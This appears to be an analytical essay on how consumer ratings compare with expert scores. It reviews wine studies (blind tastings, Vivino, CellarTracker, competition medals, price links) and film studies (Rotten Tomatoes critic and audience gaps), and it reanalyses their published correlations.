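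In his first study, published in 2001, each pair consisted of the same wine from two vintages. In his vintage chart, Robert Parker had rated one vintage between average and appalling and the other excellent or better. Tasters found the odd glass 41% of the time. Wine Gourd (2016) analysed each pair separately and found that tasters beat chance only with the Bordeaux. Wine professionals who tried the same Bordeaux did slightly better than the amateurs. Among those who found the odd glass, neither group showed a clear preference for the vintage Parker rated higher. But each pair had only 54 to 119 tasters, so the test could easily have missed small differences between the other vintages.

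Weil's second study, from 2005, compared producers' regular wines with their "reserve" bottlings, which they make from selected grapes or barrels and sell for more. Tasters found the odd glass 40% of the time, and about half of those who found it preferred the reserve. Goldstein and colleagues write that the wines in both of Weil's studies differed in price by an order of magnitude. According to Wine Gourd, that is wrong for the reserve wines, where the price ratios were between 1.13 and 3.57. The study therefore tests whether a reserve label is worth paying extra for, rather than comparing cheap wine with luxury wine.

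The 40% includes many lucky guesses. If 10 out of 100 tasters can taste the difference and the other 90 guess, a third of the guessers, or 30, will be right by luck, which makes 40 correct answers. On this simple model, only one in ten tasters noticed the difference, and three quarters of those whose preferences Weil counted had guessed.

This means that Weil could have missed a moderate preference for the reserve. If all 10 people who could taste the difference preferred the reserve and the 30 lucky guessers split evenly, 25 of the 40, or about 63%, would choose it. Weil found about half, which is clearly lower, so those who could taste the difference did not all prefer the reserve. But if 7 of the 10 preferred it, the total would be 22 of the 40, or 55%, which is hard to distinguish from an even split with Weil's roughly 340 correct answers.

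Weil pointed out that tasters both found the odd glass and preferred the reserve in only a fifth of the tests. Guessing would produce this result one time in six. He advised hosts who serve a reserve wine to show their guests the label, since the taste alone is unlikely to impress them. If Plassmann's results are right, the label may also make the wine taste better.

The results behind these averages varied by wine. Tasters beat chance in six of the 13 comparisons that Wine Gourd plotted. In one, they clearly preferred a $26 California Chardonnay to its $13 sibling. In another, they clearly preferred the $56 second wine from Château Latour, a famous Bordeaux estate, to its $200 first wine. A higher price sometimes buys a wine that ordinary drinkers like more, but with only one clear preference in each direction among 13 comparisons, there is no sign that it usually does.

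A third study, *Debunking Critics' Wine Words* (Weil, 2007), used wines that a critic had described in completely different words. About half of the tasters could pick the odd glass out, but those who did were no better than chance at matching the wines to the critic's descriptions. Even people who can tell two wines apart may therefore get little help from a review.

Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?* cites a 2011 test in which the psychologist Richard Wiseman asked 578 people whether wines were cheap (under £5) or expensive (over £10). They were right 53% of the time for whites and 47% for reds, where guessing would give 50%. Newspapers and wine sceptics often cite such results as evidence that quality in wine is imaginary. Wineanorak's *The Wiseman 'Study'* called the test a publicity stunt and replied that the vineyard, the season and the winemaking cause chemical differences between wines.

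The objection is a good one, because Wiseman's question required people to know what expensive wine tastes like. Someone could easily tell a light Beaujolais from a dense, oaky Bordeaux without knowing which costs more. In the Basel experiment, Werner and colleagues asked visitors to rate three wines. In the blind tastings, the ratings for intensity rose with the price, from 2.73 to 3.22 to 3.72, while those for pleasantness were 2.53, 2.68 and 2.36. The most expensive wine, to which the critic James Suckling had given 98 points, had the lowest average for pleasantness, although the differences in pleasantness could be chance. The visitors could evidently taste a difference, but it didn't make them enjoy the wine more. With only three wines, the link between price and intensity may not hold in general, and the clear glasses let people see the colour, which may have affected their ratings.

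Wine Gourd adds that Weil asked his tasters which wine they preferred, not which was better. Blind tastings by amateurs are therefore good evidence of what they enjoy, but much weaker evidence of whether they can recognise excellence.

### How consistent trained judges are

Competition judges taste blind and try to recognise excellence, but they often score the same wine differently. The winemaker Robert Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year at a major US wine competition between 2005 and 2008. He had the organisers include three glasses from the same bottle in a flight of 30 wines. Only about one judge in ten gave all three glasses scores within the same medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

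Likely causes of these swings are fatigue, the wine tasted just before, and the difficulty of putting a precise number on a taste. Labels and prices can't explain them because the judges didn't know the wines, and variation between bottles can't because the glasses came from one bottle. A critic who sees the label may look more consistent than these judges simply because he remembers what he thought of the wine last time.

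Averaging makes experts' scores more reliable, as it does with crowds. If two experts' blind scores correlate at 0.2 to 0.5, as in the earlier studies, the average score of a four-judge panel has a reliability of 0.50 to 0.80. A panel's medal is therefore considerably more informative than one judge's score, but luck can still affect the result, especially for a wine near the border between silver and gold.

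Random errors of this kind also make the slope of ratings against price in Goldstein's tastings less certain, though they don't push it up or down on average. With only about 60 trained tasters, a real preference for expensive wine could well produce the borderline result he found.

Studies of critics' scores find a clearer link with price than Goldstein's tastings did. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Edward Oczkowski and Hristos Doucouliagos combined more than 180 statistical models of wine prices and found an average correlation of 0.30 between price and quality rating, after allowing for the other characteristics in each model. In Goldstein's tastings the correlation was about −0.03 for trained and untrained tasters together.

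The two figures are not directly comparable. Many of the ratings in the price models come from critics and wine guides, whose reviewers have more training than Goldstein's volunteers and don't always taste blind. Ratings also affect prices. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study in which Robert Parker's scores raised the price of Bordeaux, so critics' high scores can create part of the correlation. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.30 means that price and rating share only about 9% of their variation. A shopper who wanted wines that critics rate highly would often go wrong by buying the more expensive bottle.

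## Wine app ratings compared with critics' scores

Users of the wine app Vivino and critics agree only moderately about red Bordeaux, even though the users and most of the critics know which wine they are tasting. Critics agree more closely with one another than with Vivino users.

Kopsacheilis and colleagues collected Vivino ratings in July 2020 for the 2004 to 2016 vintages of 60 châteaux. They kept the wines that at least three of eight critics or outlets had scored from the barrel, which left 39,035 Vivino ratings of 371 wines from 41 châteaux. They treated each wine's average Vivino rating as the score of a ninth critic. The last column below averages the correlations they published for each pair of critics.

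| Critic or outlet | Wines in common with Vivino | Correlation with Vivino | Mean correlation with the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Advocate | 223 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Jeff Leve | 153 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| René Gabriel | 200 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Neal Martin | 189 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Tim Atkin | 168 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| James Suckling | 208 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Jancis Robinson | 351 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Decanter | 360 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
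| Average | | 0.40 | 0.57 |

All eight critics agree with other critics more than with Vivino users, though for the Wine Advocate the difference is tiny. Decanter is the outlier, agreeing with other critics about as well as Robinson does but hardly at all with Vivino users. With 360 wines in common, this is unlikely to be chance. Without Decanter, the average correlation with Vivino would be 0.43.

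Critics also differ a lot among themselves. Martin's and Leve's scores correlate at 0.78, but Atkin's and the Wine Advocate's correlate at only 0.25 on the 48 wines they both scored. Vivino ratings are therefore a better guide to the Wine Advocate's scores than Atkin's scores are.

### The weather test

For their check against the weather, Kopsacheilis and colleagues relied on the fact that Bordeaux grapes do best in a warm growing season with a dry August, when there is less mildew and rot. The researchers gave each château its own baseline, so that they were comparing its vintages with one another and not with a grander neighbour's. They measured the effects in standard deviations of the average ratings:

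| Change in the weather | Effect on Vivino ratings | Effect on critics' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C warmer from April to August | +0.63 | +0.83 |
| 50 mm more rain in August | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| 1°C warmer in September | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| 100 mm more rain from October to March | +0.06 (could be chance) | +0.28 |

The standard deviation of the Vivino averages is 0.24 stars, so an extra degree in the growing season raises a wine's rating by about 0.15 stars. Both groups respond to summer warmth and August rain as viticulture predicts. The September result is more surprising, because earlier research in cool wine regions generally found that heat improved the wine. Kopsacheilis and colleagues suggest this result may be an early sign of damage from global warming.

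The weather and a steady trend over the years together explain about 40% of the variation in a château's Vivino scores from vintage to vintage, and about 63% of the variation in critics' scores. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 41% and 61%.) The researchers think critics' scores may follow the weather more closely because amateurs' tastes vary more. But averaging 73 ratings, the typical number here, should even out most of those differences in taste. Another possibility is that critics, who taste a whole vintage at once and know what the season was like, expect better wine after a good summer.

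Vivino users can see the vintage on the label too, and many Bordeaux drinkers know that 2005 was a great year and 2013 a poor one. Their ratings could follow the weather partly because they know a vintage's reputation. The 371 wines also share only 13 sets of weather, and the model has six terms for weather and time, so the test has less data than the number of wines suggests. It's good evidence that Vivino ratings aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that users can taste the effects of the weather.

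### Wines to drink now and wines to keep

With the weather held constant, critics' scores rose by 0.12 standard deviations with each later vintage, while Vivino ratings fell by 0.03. Kopsacheilis and colleagues attribute the difference to users rating how enjoyable a wine is now, while critics rate its potential. In 2020, wines from 2016 had had far less time to lose their astringency than wines from 2004.

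The ratings fit this account, since in all 13 vintages users who posted later in a wine's life tended to rate it higher. When the researchers added the wine's average age at the time of the reviews to their model, each extra year was associated with a rating 0.18 standard deviations higher, or about 0.04 stars. The trend across vintages also changed from −0.03 to +0.10, close to the critics' trend, so Vivino users apparently rated recent vintages lower only because the wines were young.

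Kopsacheilis and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by the Global Wine Score team, which compared critics' barrel scores with the same critics' later scores. If critics ignored a wine's potential, their scores should rise as it matures, but on average they stayed level or fell slightly. However, not every critic includes all of a wine's potential in the score. The Wine Independent, a critics' publication, gives barrel samples a range, such as 95–97, and adds a plus sign to a score when the wine could well earn a higher one later.

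Ageing could account for much of the disagreement. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if people had drunk every vintage at the same age, so that the Vivino trend was +0.10, the correlation between Vivino and a typical critic would rise from 0.40 to about 0.54, compared with 0.57 between critics. The calculation assumes that the trends are unrelated to the weather and that the model has separated a wine's age from its vintage, which is difficult because older vintages nearly always have older reviews.

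The evidence on age has two further problems. For any one vintage, reviews of older bottles are also more recent, so if Vivino users became more generous over the years, ratings would rise with age even if the wine didn't improve. Comparing bottles of different ages that people drank in the same year would help with this. People who keep a bottle for 12 years may also have bought a better one to begin with. Comparing ratings from users who drank the same wine young and again when it was mature would help with that problem.

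### Whose advice predicts an amateur's taste

A drinker choosing a bottle may care less about correlations than about whose advice to follow. Analytis and colleagues tested this with 1,978 Bordeaux wines, 14 critics or outlets and 120 active Vivino users. They simulated a recommender system that uses the k-nearest-neighbours method, where k is the number of advisers. It works as follows:

1. Hide ten of an amateur's ratings.
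2. Use the remaining ratings to calculate the amateur's correlation with each possible adviser. If the two have five or fewer wines in common, use the amateur's average correlation with other people instead.
3. For each hidden wine, find the k most similar advisers who rated it.
4. Average the advisers' z-scores for the wine, giving more weight to those with higher correlations and none to those with negative ones.
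5. Use these predictions to choose the better wine in each of the 45 possible pairs, and count how often the amateur's own ratings agree.

Suppose an amateur has two advisers, whose ratings correlate with the amateur's at 0.6 and 0.3. The first rated a wine one standard deviation above their own average, and the second rated it half a standard deviation below theirs. The prediction is the average of these two scores weighted by correlation, (0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.5, so the amateur should like the wine somewhat more than usual.

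Analytis and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. For the average amateur, critics' advice was over three percentage points more accurate than amateurs' advice, whatever the number of advisers. Even the single most similar critic did over one point better than a group of similar amateurs. Three points is between one and two extra correct answers in 45 choices, so critics have a real but small advantage.

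Critics' ratings contain less noise, and the average critic had rated 53% of the wines, compared with 4.7% for the average amateur. Two amateurs with only six wines in common can seem to have identical tastes by chance, and a system that searches 119 other amateurs for the best match will often pick one of these chance matches. This probably explains why adding amateurs to the pool of critics made the predictions worse when the system used fewer than five advisers. With five or more, the mixed pool did slightly better than critics alone. Some amateurs still got their best advice from other amateurs.

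To check whether the number of ratings mattered, the researchers deleted critics' ratings at random until critics had rated as few wines as amateurs. The average correlations hardly changed. They didn't repeat this check for the predictions, so some of the critics' advantage may come from having rated more wines. That possibility matters to anyone who wants to conclude that critics have more representative taste, though not to a drinker who is just looking for advice.

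### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The correlation between amateurs and critics, corrected for unreliability in the scores and estimated from the published figures, is about 0.54 for the first study and 0.89 for the second. If the reliability of the Vivino averages were 0.80 instead of 0.96, the first figure would rise only to 0.59.

Noise in the Vivino averages can't explain the difference. Correcting for noise would raise the first study's 0.40 to 0.89 only if the averages had a reliability of 0.35. With 73 ratings per wine, reliability that low would require the correlation between two ordinary users' ratings to be below 0.01. Even a correlation of 0.05 would give a reliability of about 0.79.

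A more likely explanation is that the second study's amateurs were enthusiasts, who had rated about 93 of the wines on average. Between 15 and 20 of them agreed with the other amateurs better than a typical critic did, and Analytis and colleagues write that some would have been hard to tell from critics by their correlations alone. Most people who rate a Bordeaux on Vivino have probably tried fewer of these wines.

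Some of these enthusiasts may also copy critics' scores. But they would have to copy a lot to explain the whole difference, because the correlation between an amateur and a critic would have to fall from the observed 0.36 to about 0.22 without copying. Reading critics can also change what people enjoy, and an amateur who has learned from Robert Parker to love ripe, powerful wines does share his taste.

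The first study used raw stars instead of z-scores, which may also have lowered its correlation with critics. Someone who usually drinks supermarket wine may give a modest château five stars, while someone used to first growths gives a better wine four. Raw averages would then understate the difference between the two wines.

Wine age is a less convincing explanation for the gap. Both studies compared barrel scores with ratings of bottled wine, so age should have lowered both estimates. The second is still 0.89, so the committed amateurs may have allowed for a young wine's potential or waited longer to open it.

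The difference in raters probably matters most, followed by the use of raw stars. For ordinary Vivino users, the true figure is likely between the two estimates, perhaps 0.6 to 0.8. A simple check would be to have the 120 amateurs rate the first study's 371 wines. If their average ratings correlated with a typical critic's at nearly 0.7, rather than staying near 0.4, the choice of raters would explain the gap.

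### Collectors and competition juries

*The Buyer's Dilemma* (Gokcekus and Nottebaum, 2011) compared community scores from CellarTracker, a site where wine enthusiasts rate wines, with those of Robert Parker, Wine Spectator and Stephen Tanzer for 120 Bordeaux wines from the 2005 vintage. The three experts agreed with one another more than with the community, whose scores were closest to Tanzer's. Because all the wines came from one vintage, a shared preference for good years could not have increased the agreement.

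The community's average score was lower than any of the experts', and 1.6 points below Parker's. According to Vinography's *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Wine Critic Ratings*, one explanation Gokcekus and Nottebaum offer for the disagreement with Parker is that drinkers resent his influence and deliberately score against him. Vinography doubts this, since drinkers would have to know his score for the bottle in front of them. A simpler explanation for the lower average is that the community scores more strictly, which it could do whether or not it prefers different wines.

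In 2016, the news site Vox compared CellarTracker scores for thousands of wines with those from the Wine Advocate, Jancis Robinson and Tanzer's International Wine Cellar. According to VinePair's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wine Takes*, Vox found that amateurs and experts ranked the wines very similarly and concluded that paying for expert opinions was a waste of money. Wine Gourd (2016) objected that Vox's graphs did not support its claim that the amateurs' scores were just as good. Similar rankings also don't show that paying for expert opinions is a waste. If CellarTracker users look up critics' scores before posting their own, the free scores are good partly because of the paid ones.

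Competition juries taste blind, so a wine's reputation can't influence them, though it can still influence Vivino users. Cunev, in *Crowdsourced the assessment of wine rating* (2025), matched Vivino ratings with competition results for about 85,000 wines. He converted each wine's medals into a score out of 100, giving more weight to prestigious competitions. The correlation with Vivino was 0.38 for South African wines, 0.18 for French, 0.14 for American and close to zero for Georgian. For Bordeaux it was 0.16, well below the 0.40 between Vivino and the critics.

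Among American reds, 10% scored above 90 on Vivino's converted scale but below 80 in competitions, while only 6% scored above 90 on both. Cunev suggests that labels, brand loyalty and the occasion influence Vivino users. They may well do so, but his correlations would be low even without those influences, because every wine in the comparison had won a medal, which excluded the worst wines, and because individual medals are unreliable. His matching procedure also removed words such as "Reserve" from wine names, which may have paired some producers' ordinary wines with their better ones. The 0.16 correlation for Bordeaux is therefore not a fair measure of how much juries and drinkers disagree.

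Cunev also calculated Chatterjee's xi, which can detect curved relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. It was 0.49 for France, so medals and Vivino ratings may be more closely related there than the correlation of 0.18 suggests. This doesn't necessarily mean that wines with better medals have better ratings.

### Which ratings go with higher prices

In *From Gurus to Geeks*, Bazen, Cardebat and Dubois (2022) compared user and expert ratings with the prices of 36,970 French red wines on Vivino. Each wine had at least one expert score and ten user ratings. The correlation between user and expert scores was between 0.4 and 0.5, so the moderate agreement over Bordeaux seems to hold for French reds generally.

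The researchers converted users' star ratings to the experts' scale by matching ranks, so that a rating of about 4.0 became 90 points. They then estimated how price changes with each score, holding the other score, the region and the vintage constant. A wine with one more point from users costs about 11% more, and a wine with one more point from experts costs about 6% more. At the median price of €34, those differences are roughly €4 and €2.

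Bazen and colleagues conclude that users now influence prices more than experts do, but there is reason to doubt this. Over two thirds of the wines had a score from only one expert, while the user scores were averages of ten or more ratings. A single score is usually noisier than an average, and noise weakens a score's measured link with price. The experts' scores would therefore look less important even if buyers cared equally about both.

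Prices could also influence users' ratings. Vivino shows users the price, and people tend to enjoy wine more when they think it is expensive. Gokcekus and Nottebaum likewise found that prices correlated more closely with CellarTracker scores than with experts' scores, and considered the influence of price on ratings as a possible reason.

Bazen and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the number of ratings a wine had received to isolate the part of its rating that price could not have affected. That works only if the number of ratings has no other connection with price. But cheap wines sell more bottles and so can collect more ratings, which makes the test unconvincing.

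An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher decides which recommendation people see. Bazen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Thrane tested how reviews affected Norwegian consumers' intentions to buy red wine. For expensive wines, a good expert review made people more inclined to buy, while recommendations from other drinkers had no effect. For mid-priced wines, both made people more inclined to buy, but the expert review had a larger effect. The experiment measured intentions rather than purchases, and Norwegians may not be typical, but the result is better evidence of influence than a correlation with price.

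Expert scores may matter most for expensive wine. In the French data, the link between expert scores and price was about 38% stronger near the top of the price range than near the bottom, while the link between user ratings and price changed much less. Dubois, Georgantzis and Cardebat (2025) reviewed the research on wine ratings in *External Evaluations under Quality Uncertainty* and similarly concluded that professional reviews meet buyers' needs only for fine wines, and that influence is moving to informal sources online. Someone spending €200 on a bottle to keep for 15 years has good reason to want a critic's forecast, but for a €12 dinner wine, buyers mostly need to know whether other people enjoyed it.

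## Audience and critic scores for films

Rotten Tomatoes scores a film by the percentage of its reviews that are favourable, whereas wine scores are nearly always averages or a single critic's number. The Rotten Tomatoes method can produce a wide gap between critic and audience scores even when both groups feel much the same about a film.

Imagine two films with ten reviews each, marked out of 10, and suppose that a 6 counts as positive and a 5 does not:

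| Film | Critics' marks | Average mark | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant comedy | Ten 6s | 6.0 | 100% |
| Divisive drama | Five 10s and five 5s | 7.5 | 50% |

The comedy gets a perfect score although no critic thought it more than decent. The site labels the drama "rotten", although half the critics adored it and its average rating is a point and a half higher than the comedy's. Someone choosing a film for a family evening might still sensibly prefer the comedy, since nobody disliked it, but the drama is the better choice for someone hoping to find a new favourite.

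Audience ratings must be higher than critics' ratings to count as positive, at least 3.5 stars out of five, or 7 out of 10. If ten viewers also gave the comedy a 6, the site would show a critic score of 100% and an audience score of 0%, even though all twenty people rated the film identically.

Real ratings vary, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose that critics and viewers both give a film 3.25 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and that three stars from a critic counts as positive. If the ratings follow a bell curve and are rounded to half stars, about 75% of the critics and 50% of the viewers will rate the film positively. The 25-point gap comes entirely from the different cut-offs.

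The Stochastic Parrot's *Critics vs. audiences on Rotten Tomatoes, by genre* (2026), an automated analysis of 17,388 films, found that audience scores were on average only 0.2 points lower than critics' scores. Viewers probably give more stars than critics do, because the scores are similar even though a viewer's rating has to be higher than a critic's to count as positive. A film with 80% from both groups, for example, probably got higher ratings from its audience.

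### A famous gap and who created it

By July 2026, the Rotten Tomatoes page for *Star Wars: The Last Jedi*, released in December 2017, showed 91% from 483 critics' reviews and 41% from more than 100,000 user ratings. Critics also rated the film highly, with an average mark of 8.2 out of 10 across the first 203 reviews, according to Looper's *Star Wars: The Last Jedi's Rotten Tomatoes Score Revealed*.

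The audience's average is much harder to guess. It would be highest, at 3.8 stars, or 7.6 out of 10, if the satisfied 41% all gave five stars and everyone else gave three. That is close to the critics' figure. It would be lowest, at about 1.7 stars, or 3.5 out of 10, if the 41% gave 3.5 stars and everyone else gave half a star, the lowest rating the site allows. Most people who rated the film gave it three stars or fewer, so the audience did disagree with the critics, but the 50-point gap doesn't measure by how much.

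The audience score also depends on who rated the film. Anyone with an account could rate it, whether or not they had seen it. The Independent's *Do audiences actually hate Episode 8?* reported an audience score of 56% after the opening weekend. The score has since fallen to 41%, so fewer than 41% of the later ratings must have been positive.

The next film in the series, *The Rise of Skywalker*, has the opposite gap, with 51% from critics and 86% from audiences on its Rotten Tomatoes page. That audience score comes from verified ticket buyers. Some of the 45-point difference between the two films' audience scores may reflect this change in who rated them, so the difference is poor evidence of how much more the public liked the later film.

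In 2019, Rotten Tomatoes stopped people from rating films before release and then introduced verified ratings, as CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Rolls Out New Policy For Audience Score To Fight Trolling* explains. In 2024 it added a "Verified Hot" badge for films with an audience score of at least 90%, from at least 500 verified ratings for a wide release or 250 for a limited one, according to Rotten Tomatoes.

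Verification still covers only part of the audience. As of June 2026, Rotten Tomatoes allowed one verified rating per purchase, so a parent who buys four tickets gets one rating for the whole family. People who watch at home can't give a verified rating.

People who book ahead for a sequel also tend to be fans. *The 2026 Movies With the Biggest Difference in Rotten Tomatoes* (Singer, September 2026) lists the year's 15 widest gaps between critic and audience scores, and the audience score was higher in most of them. Singer attributes many of the gaps to fans who care about what a film represents and want it to succeed. That is plausible, but, as with *Melania*, fans' honest ratings would be high anyway.

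Organised campaigns can distort a score in either direction. Hostile users targeted *Captain Marvel* before the 2019 changes, and Rotten Tomatoes now puts some popular titles under "Community Watch", which requires unverified users to write a review with their star rating. On Rotten Tomatoes, verified ticket buyers still give *Melania* 99%, against 9% from critics. Black Enterprise reported an IMDb rating of 1.3 out of 10, and TheWrap's *‘Melania’ Doc Has the Biggest Critics vs. Audience Review Gap* reported that IMDb had detected "unusual voting activity" among more than 44,000 ratings. Neither audience score is much use to an undecided viewer. Campaigns may explain some famous gaps between audiences and critics, but such cases are too rare to explain most ordinary ones. Cantone and Tomaselli (2023) found only 218 extremely polarised items among 40,665 on Metacritic, about one in 190, and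 linked them particularly to political controversies in the United States.

### Critics, quality and popularity

Critics and audiences agree about most films far more than they did about *The Last Jedi*. In *Taste versus the Market*, Holbrook and Addis (2007) compared critics' average marks on Rotten Tomatoes with average IMDb ratings. The correlation was 0.917 for 219 films from 2000 and 0.874 for 192 films from 2003. Some IMDb users had no doubt read the reviews, which could have raised both correlations. But Holbrook and Addis cite earlier research in which IMDb ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of a nationally representative sample of 1,970 people, so IMDb users' taste was apparently not very unusual.

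Holbrook and Addis found that critics' marks correlated only weakly with a film's popularity, at 0.250 for the 2000 films and 0.260 for the 2003 films. They measured popularity by the number of IMDb votes a film received in the two years or so after the period from which they took its rating. They used the logarithm of this number so that a few blockbusters would not dominate the results.

They suspected that marketing was hiding a stronger link. To test this, they combined the number of opening screens, US box office takings and video rentals into an index of market success. In the 2000 sample, successful films got more votes (a correlation of 0.603) but worse reviews (−0.292). Big releases were therefore attracting votes to films that critics liked less. The partial correlation removes the part of each measure that market success predicts:

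(0.250 + 0.292 × 0.603) / √((1 − 0.292²) × (1 − 0.603²)) ≈ 0.56

Using a regression to allow for market success instead gives a coefficient of 0.466 for reviews. If two films were equally successful but one had reviews a standard deviation better, the logarithm of its votes would be expected to be about half a standard deviation higher. For the 2003 films, the partial correlation was 0.546 and the coefficient was 0.477.

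Holbrook and Addis explain the remaining link between critics' judgments and popularity as mediation by ordinary viewers. Films that critics judge excellent are mostly films that ordinary viewers also judge excellent, and viewers tend to like and recommend those films. If this is the whole explanation, critics' marks should not help predict popularity once we know the IMDb rating. After removing market success, the link from critics to ordinary viewers was 0.910 and the link from viewers' ratings to popularity was 0.695. The indirect link is the product of these, 0.633, which is smaller than either because both are below 1. Adding the direct link between critics and popularity, which was −0.074 and could be chance, gives the total of 0.559.

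The calculation fits Holbrook and Addis's explanation but tests it only weakly. Critics' marks and IMDb ratings are so similar that a regression can barely separate their effects. From the published figures, the direct link could plausibly be between about −0.32 and +0.18. Holbrook and Addis also say they have not shown that anyone reads a review, forms an opinion and then recommends the film.

A more serious problem is that the number of votes doesn't measure how much people liked a film. Holbrook and Addis assume that more votes mean that more people enjoyed or praised it, but people also rate films they hated. *The Last Jedi* has over 100,000 ratings on Rotten Tomatoes, most of them unfavourable. As a check, Holbrook and Addis show that the number of votes correlates with how often people searched for a film on IMDb, which is good evidence of interest but not of enjoyment.

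Controlling for market success doesn't solve this problem. Among films with equal takings, those with the most votes may have attracted more IMDb users, who may like critics' favourites more than other viewers do. The control could also remove some of the effect of enjoyment, because people who love a film recommend it to their friends, which raises its takings.

Holbrook and Addis describe an earlier study of music that measured enjoyment directly. Professional musicians rated the excellence of 200 performances of "My Funny Valentine", students without such expertise rated how much they enjoyed them, and a second group of students rated their excellence. The musicians' ratings correlated at 0.365 with the first group's enjoyment and at 0.548 with the second group's ratings of excellence. Film audiences' judgments of excellence may well also match critics' more closely than their enjoyment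 does, but the vote counts can't show this.

### What an individual viewer will like

A person choosing a film wants to know whether they will enjoy it, and for this even a very reliable average is only a moderate guide. Wallisch and Whritner (2017), in *Strikingly Low Agreement in the Appraisal of Motion Pictures*, asked viewers how much they had liked films they had already seen. They collected ratings from 3,204 people for 209 films from 1985 to 2004 and compared them with those of 42 critics, according to Sloat, in *Why Rotten Tomatoes Scores and Critics Reviews of Movies Clash*. Wallisch gave the average correlations in The Creativity Post's *Predicting Movie Taste*:

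| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two viewers | 0.26 |
| Two critics | 0.39 |
| IMDb rating and one viewer | 0.49 |
| Rotten Tomatoes score and one viewer | 0.33 |
| Rotten Tomatoes score and one critic | 0.55 |

Two viewers typically differed by 1.25 stars on a scale from 0 to 4. If they had the same average and spread of ratings but unrelated tastes, they would differ by about 1.45 stars. Shared taste therefore brings their ratings only slightly closer.

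*Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), a New York University press release, reports that Roger Ebert, perhaps the best-known American film critic, predicted people's ratings no better than a randomly chosen participant did. Wallisch and Whritner conclude that "something about being a critic" makes critics' recommendations unsuitable for predicting what ordinary people will like.

Averaging explains much of the contrast with Holbrook and Addis's 0.917. If two viewers' ratings correlate at 0.26, one viewer's ratings can correlate with the viewers' consensus at only about √0.26, or 0.51. The IMDb rating, at 0.49, almost reaches that limit, so no other score that is the same for everyone could predict these viewers' ratings much better. The IMDb rating still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in them.

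The Rotten Tomatoes score reaches only 65% of the limit, partly because it reduces each review to a yes or a no. One critic should correlate with the critics' consensus at √0.39, or 0.62, but correlates with the Rotten Tomatoes score at 0.55. This implies that the score correlates with the consensus at about 0.88. Dividing 0.65 by 0.88 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.73 between the critics' consensus and the viewers' consensus. This is a new estimate from Wallisch's figures, and it assumes that people's deviations from their group's consensus are independent.

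It also suggests why Ebert predicted a viewer's taste no better than a stranger did. In the Bordeaux ratings, critics predicted an amateur's taste better than other amateurs did, because critics' ratings were less noisy and the two groups' consensuses were close. Film critics' ratings are also less noisy than viewers', but their consensus is further from the audience's. With a corrected correlation of 0.73, a critic's ratings and a viewer's should correlate at about 0.23, slightly less than two viewers' ratings do.

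The choice of films may explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.917. Wallisch and Whritner used major motion pictures that many people had seen, while Holbrook and Addis included films with as few as 71 IMDb votes. Critics and audiences have more easy cases to agree on when a list includes more obscure failures. A difference in taste between IMDb users and the people in Wallisch and Whritner's study probably doesn't explain the gap, because the IMDb rating predicted those people's tastes nearly as well as possible.

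A viewer can do better than any general average by finding someone with similar taste. Wallisch calls such a person a "movie-twin" and recommends looking for one who has seen films the viewer has not. His study also found a few "superpredictors", whose ratings predicted other people's about as well as the best averages of non-critics' ratings did. A viewer would probably need a lot of data to recognise one.

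Watching more films may make people rate them more harshly, as critics do. Jonathan Plucker and colleagues compared ratings of 680 films from professional critics, users of IMDb and Box Office Mojo, and 169 students. Jarrett (2009), in *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way*, reports that the critics were the harshest and the students the most generous, with the website users in between. Students who had seen more films gave lower ratings than other students, but still higher ones than the critics or website users.

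This finding concerns the score gap, so it doesn't show that frequent viewers rank films in the same order as critics. It also doesn't show that experience made them harsher, because they may see worse films on average. Someone who sees five films a year can pick the five that look best, while someone who sees a hundred will see many bad ones. A researcher could separate these explanations by having frequent and infrequent viewers rate the same films.

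### Whether critics and audiences are drifting apart

In *Are film critics losing sync with audiences?*, Follows gives the best evidence that agreement between critics and audiences has declined. He compared Metascores with IMDb ratings for 10,449 films that opened in North America between 2000 and 2019. The correlation stayed strong but fell fairly steadily over the two decades. A general rise in critics' marks could not have caused the fall, because he correlated the scores film by film.

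Follows found two partial explanations. Cinemas were showing more films from genres that divide critics and audiences, which would lower the overall correlation even if nobody's taste had changed. Cinemas were also showing more low-budget films, and disagreement about those had grown for reasons he could not explain.

Too few reviews are probably not the explanation, because every film in Follows' data had at least ten. If two critics' scores correlate at 0.39, as in Wallisch and Whritner's study, the average of ten critics' scores has a reliability of about 0.86. Noise in the critics' scores would then lower the correlation with audience scores by at most about 7%. Another possible explanation is that low-budget films increasingly attract small, devoted audiences, whose ratings are a poor guide to how other people would have rated those films, but Follows' figures can't confirm this.

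Day and Kim (2023), in *Investigating polarisation in critic and audience review scores*, found a more stable pattern in 225 films from 2002 to 2016. In all five three-year periods, critics' scores on different sites correlated more strongly with one another than with audience scores. But each period averages only 45 films, so a true correlation of 0.70 could easily come out at 0.55 or 0.80, and a gradual decline like the one Follows found might not show up.

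Day and Kim interpret the pattern as polarisation, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Rotten Tomatoes and Metacritic draw on many of the same reviews, so their critic scores would correlate strongly even if critics had the same tastes as everyone else.

Stat Significant's *Is Rotten Tomatoes Still Reliable?* (2025) finds that the yearly averages of critic and audience scores moved together until 2016, the year Fandango bought the site. After that, critics' scores rose relative to the audience's, while the number of reviewers per mainstream release increased by 40 to 70. Many of the new reviewers wrote for little-known outlets. Rotten Tomatoes says it wanted a more diverse group of critics, but Stat Significant points out that Fandango sells tickets and so also benefits from higher scores.

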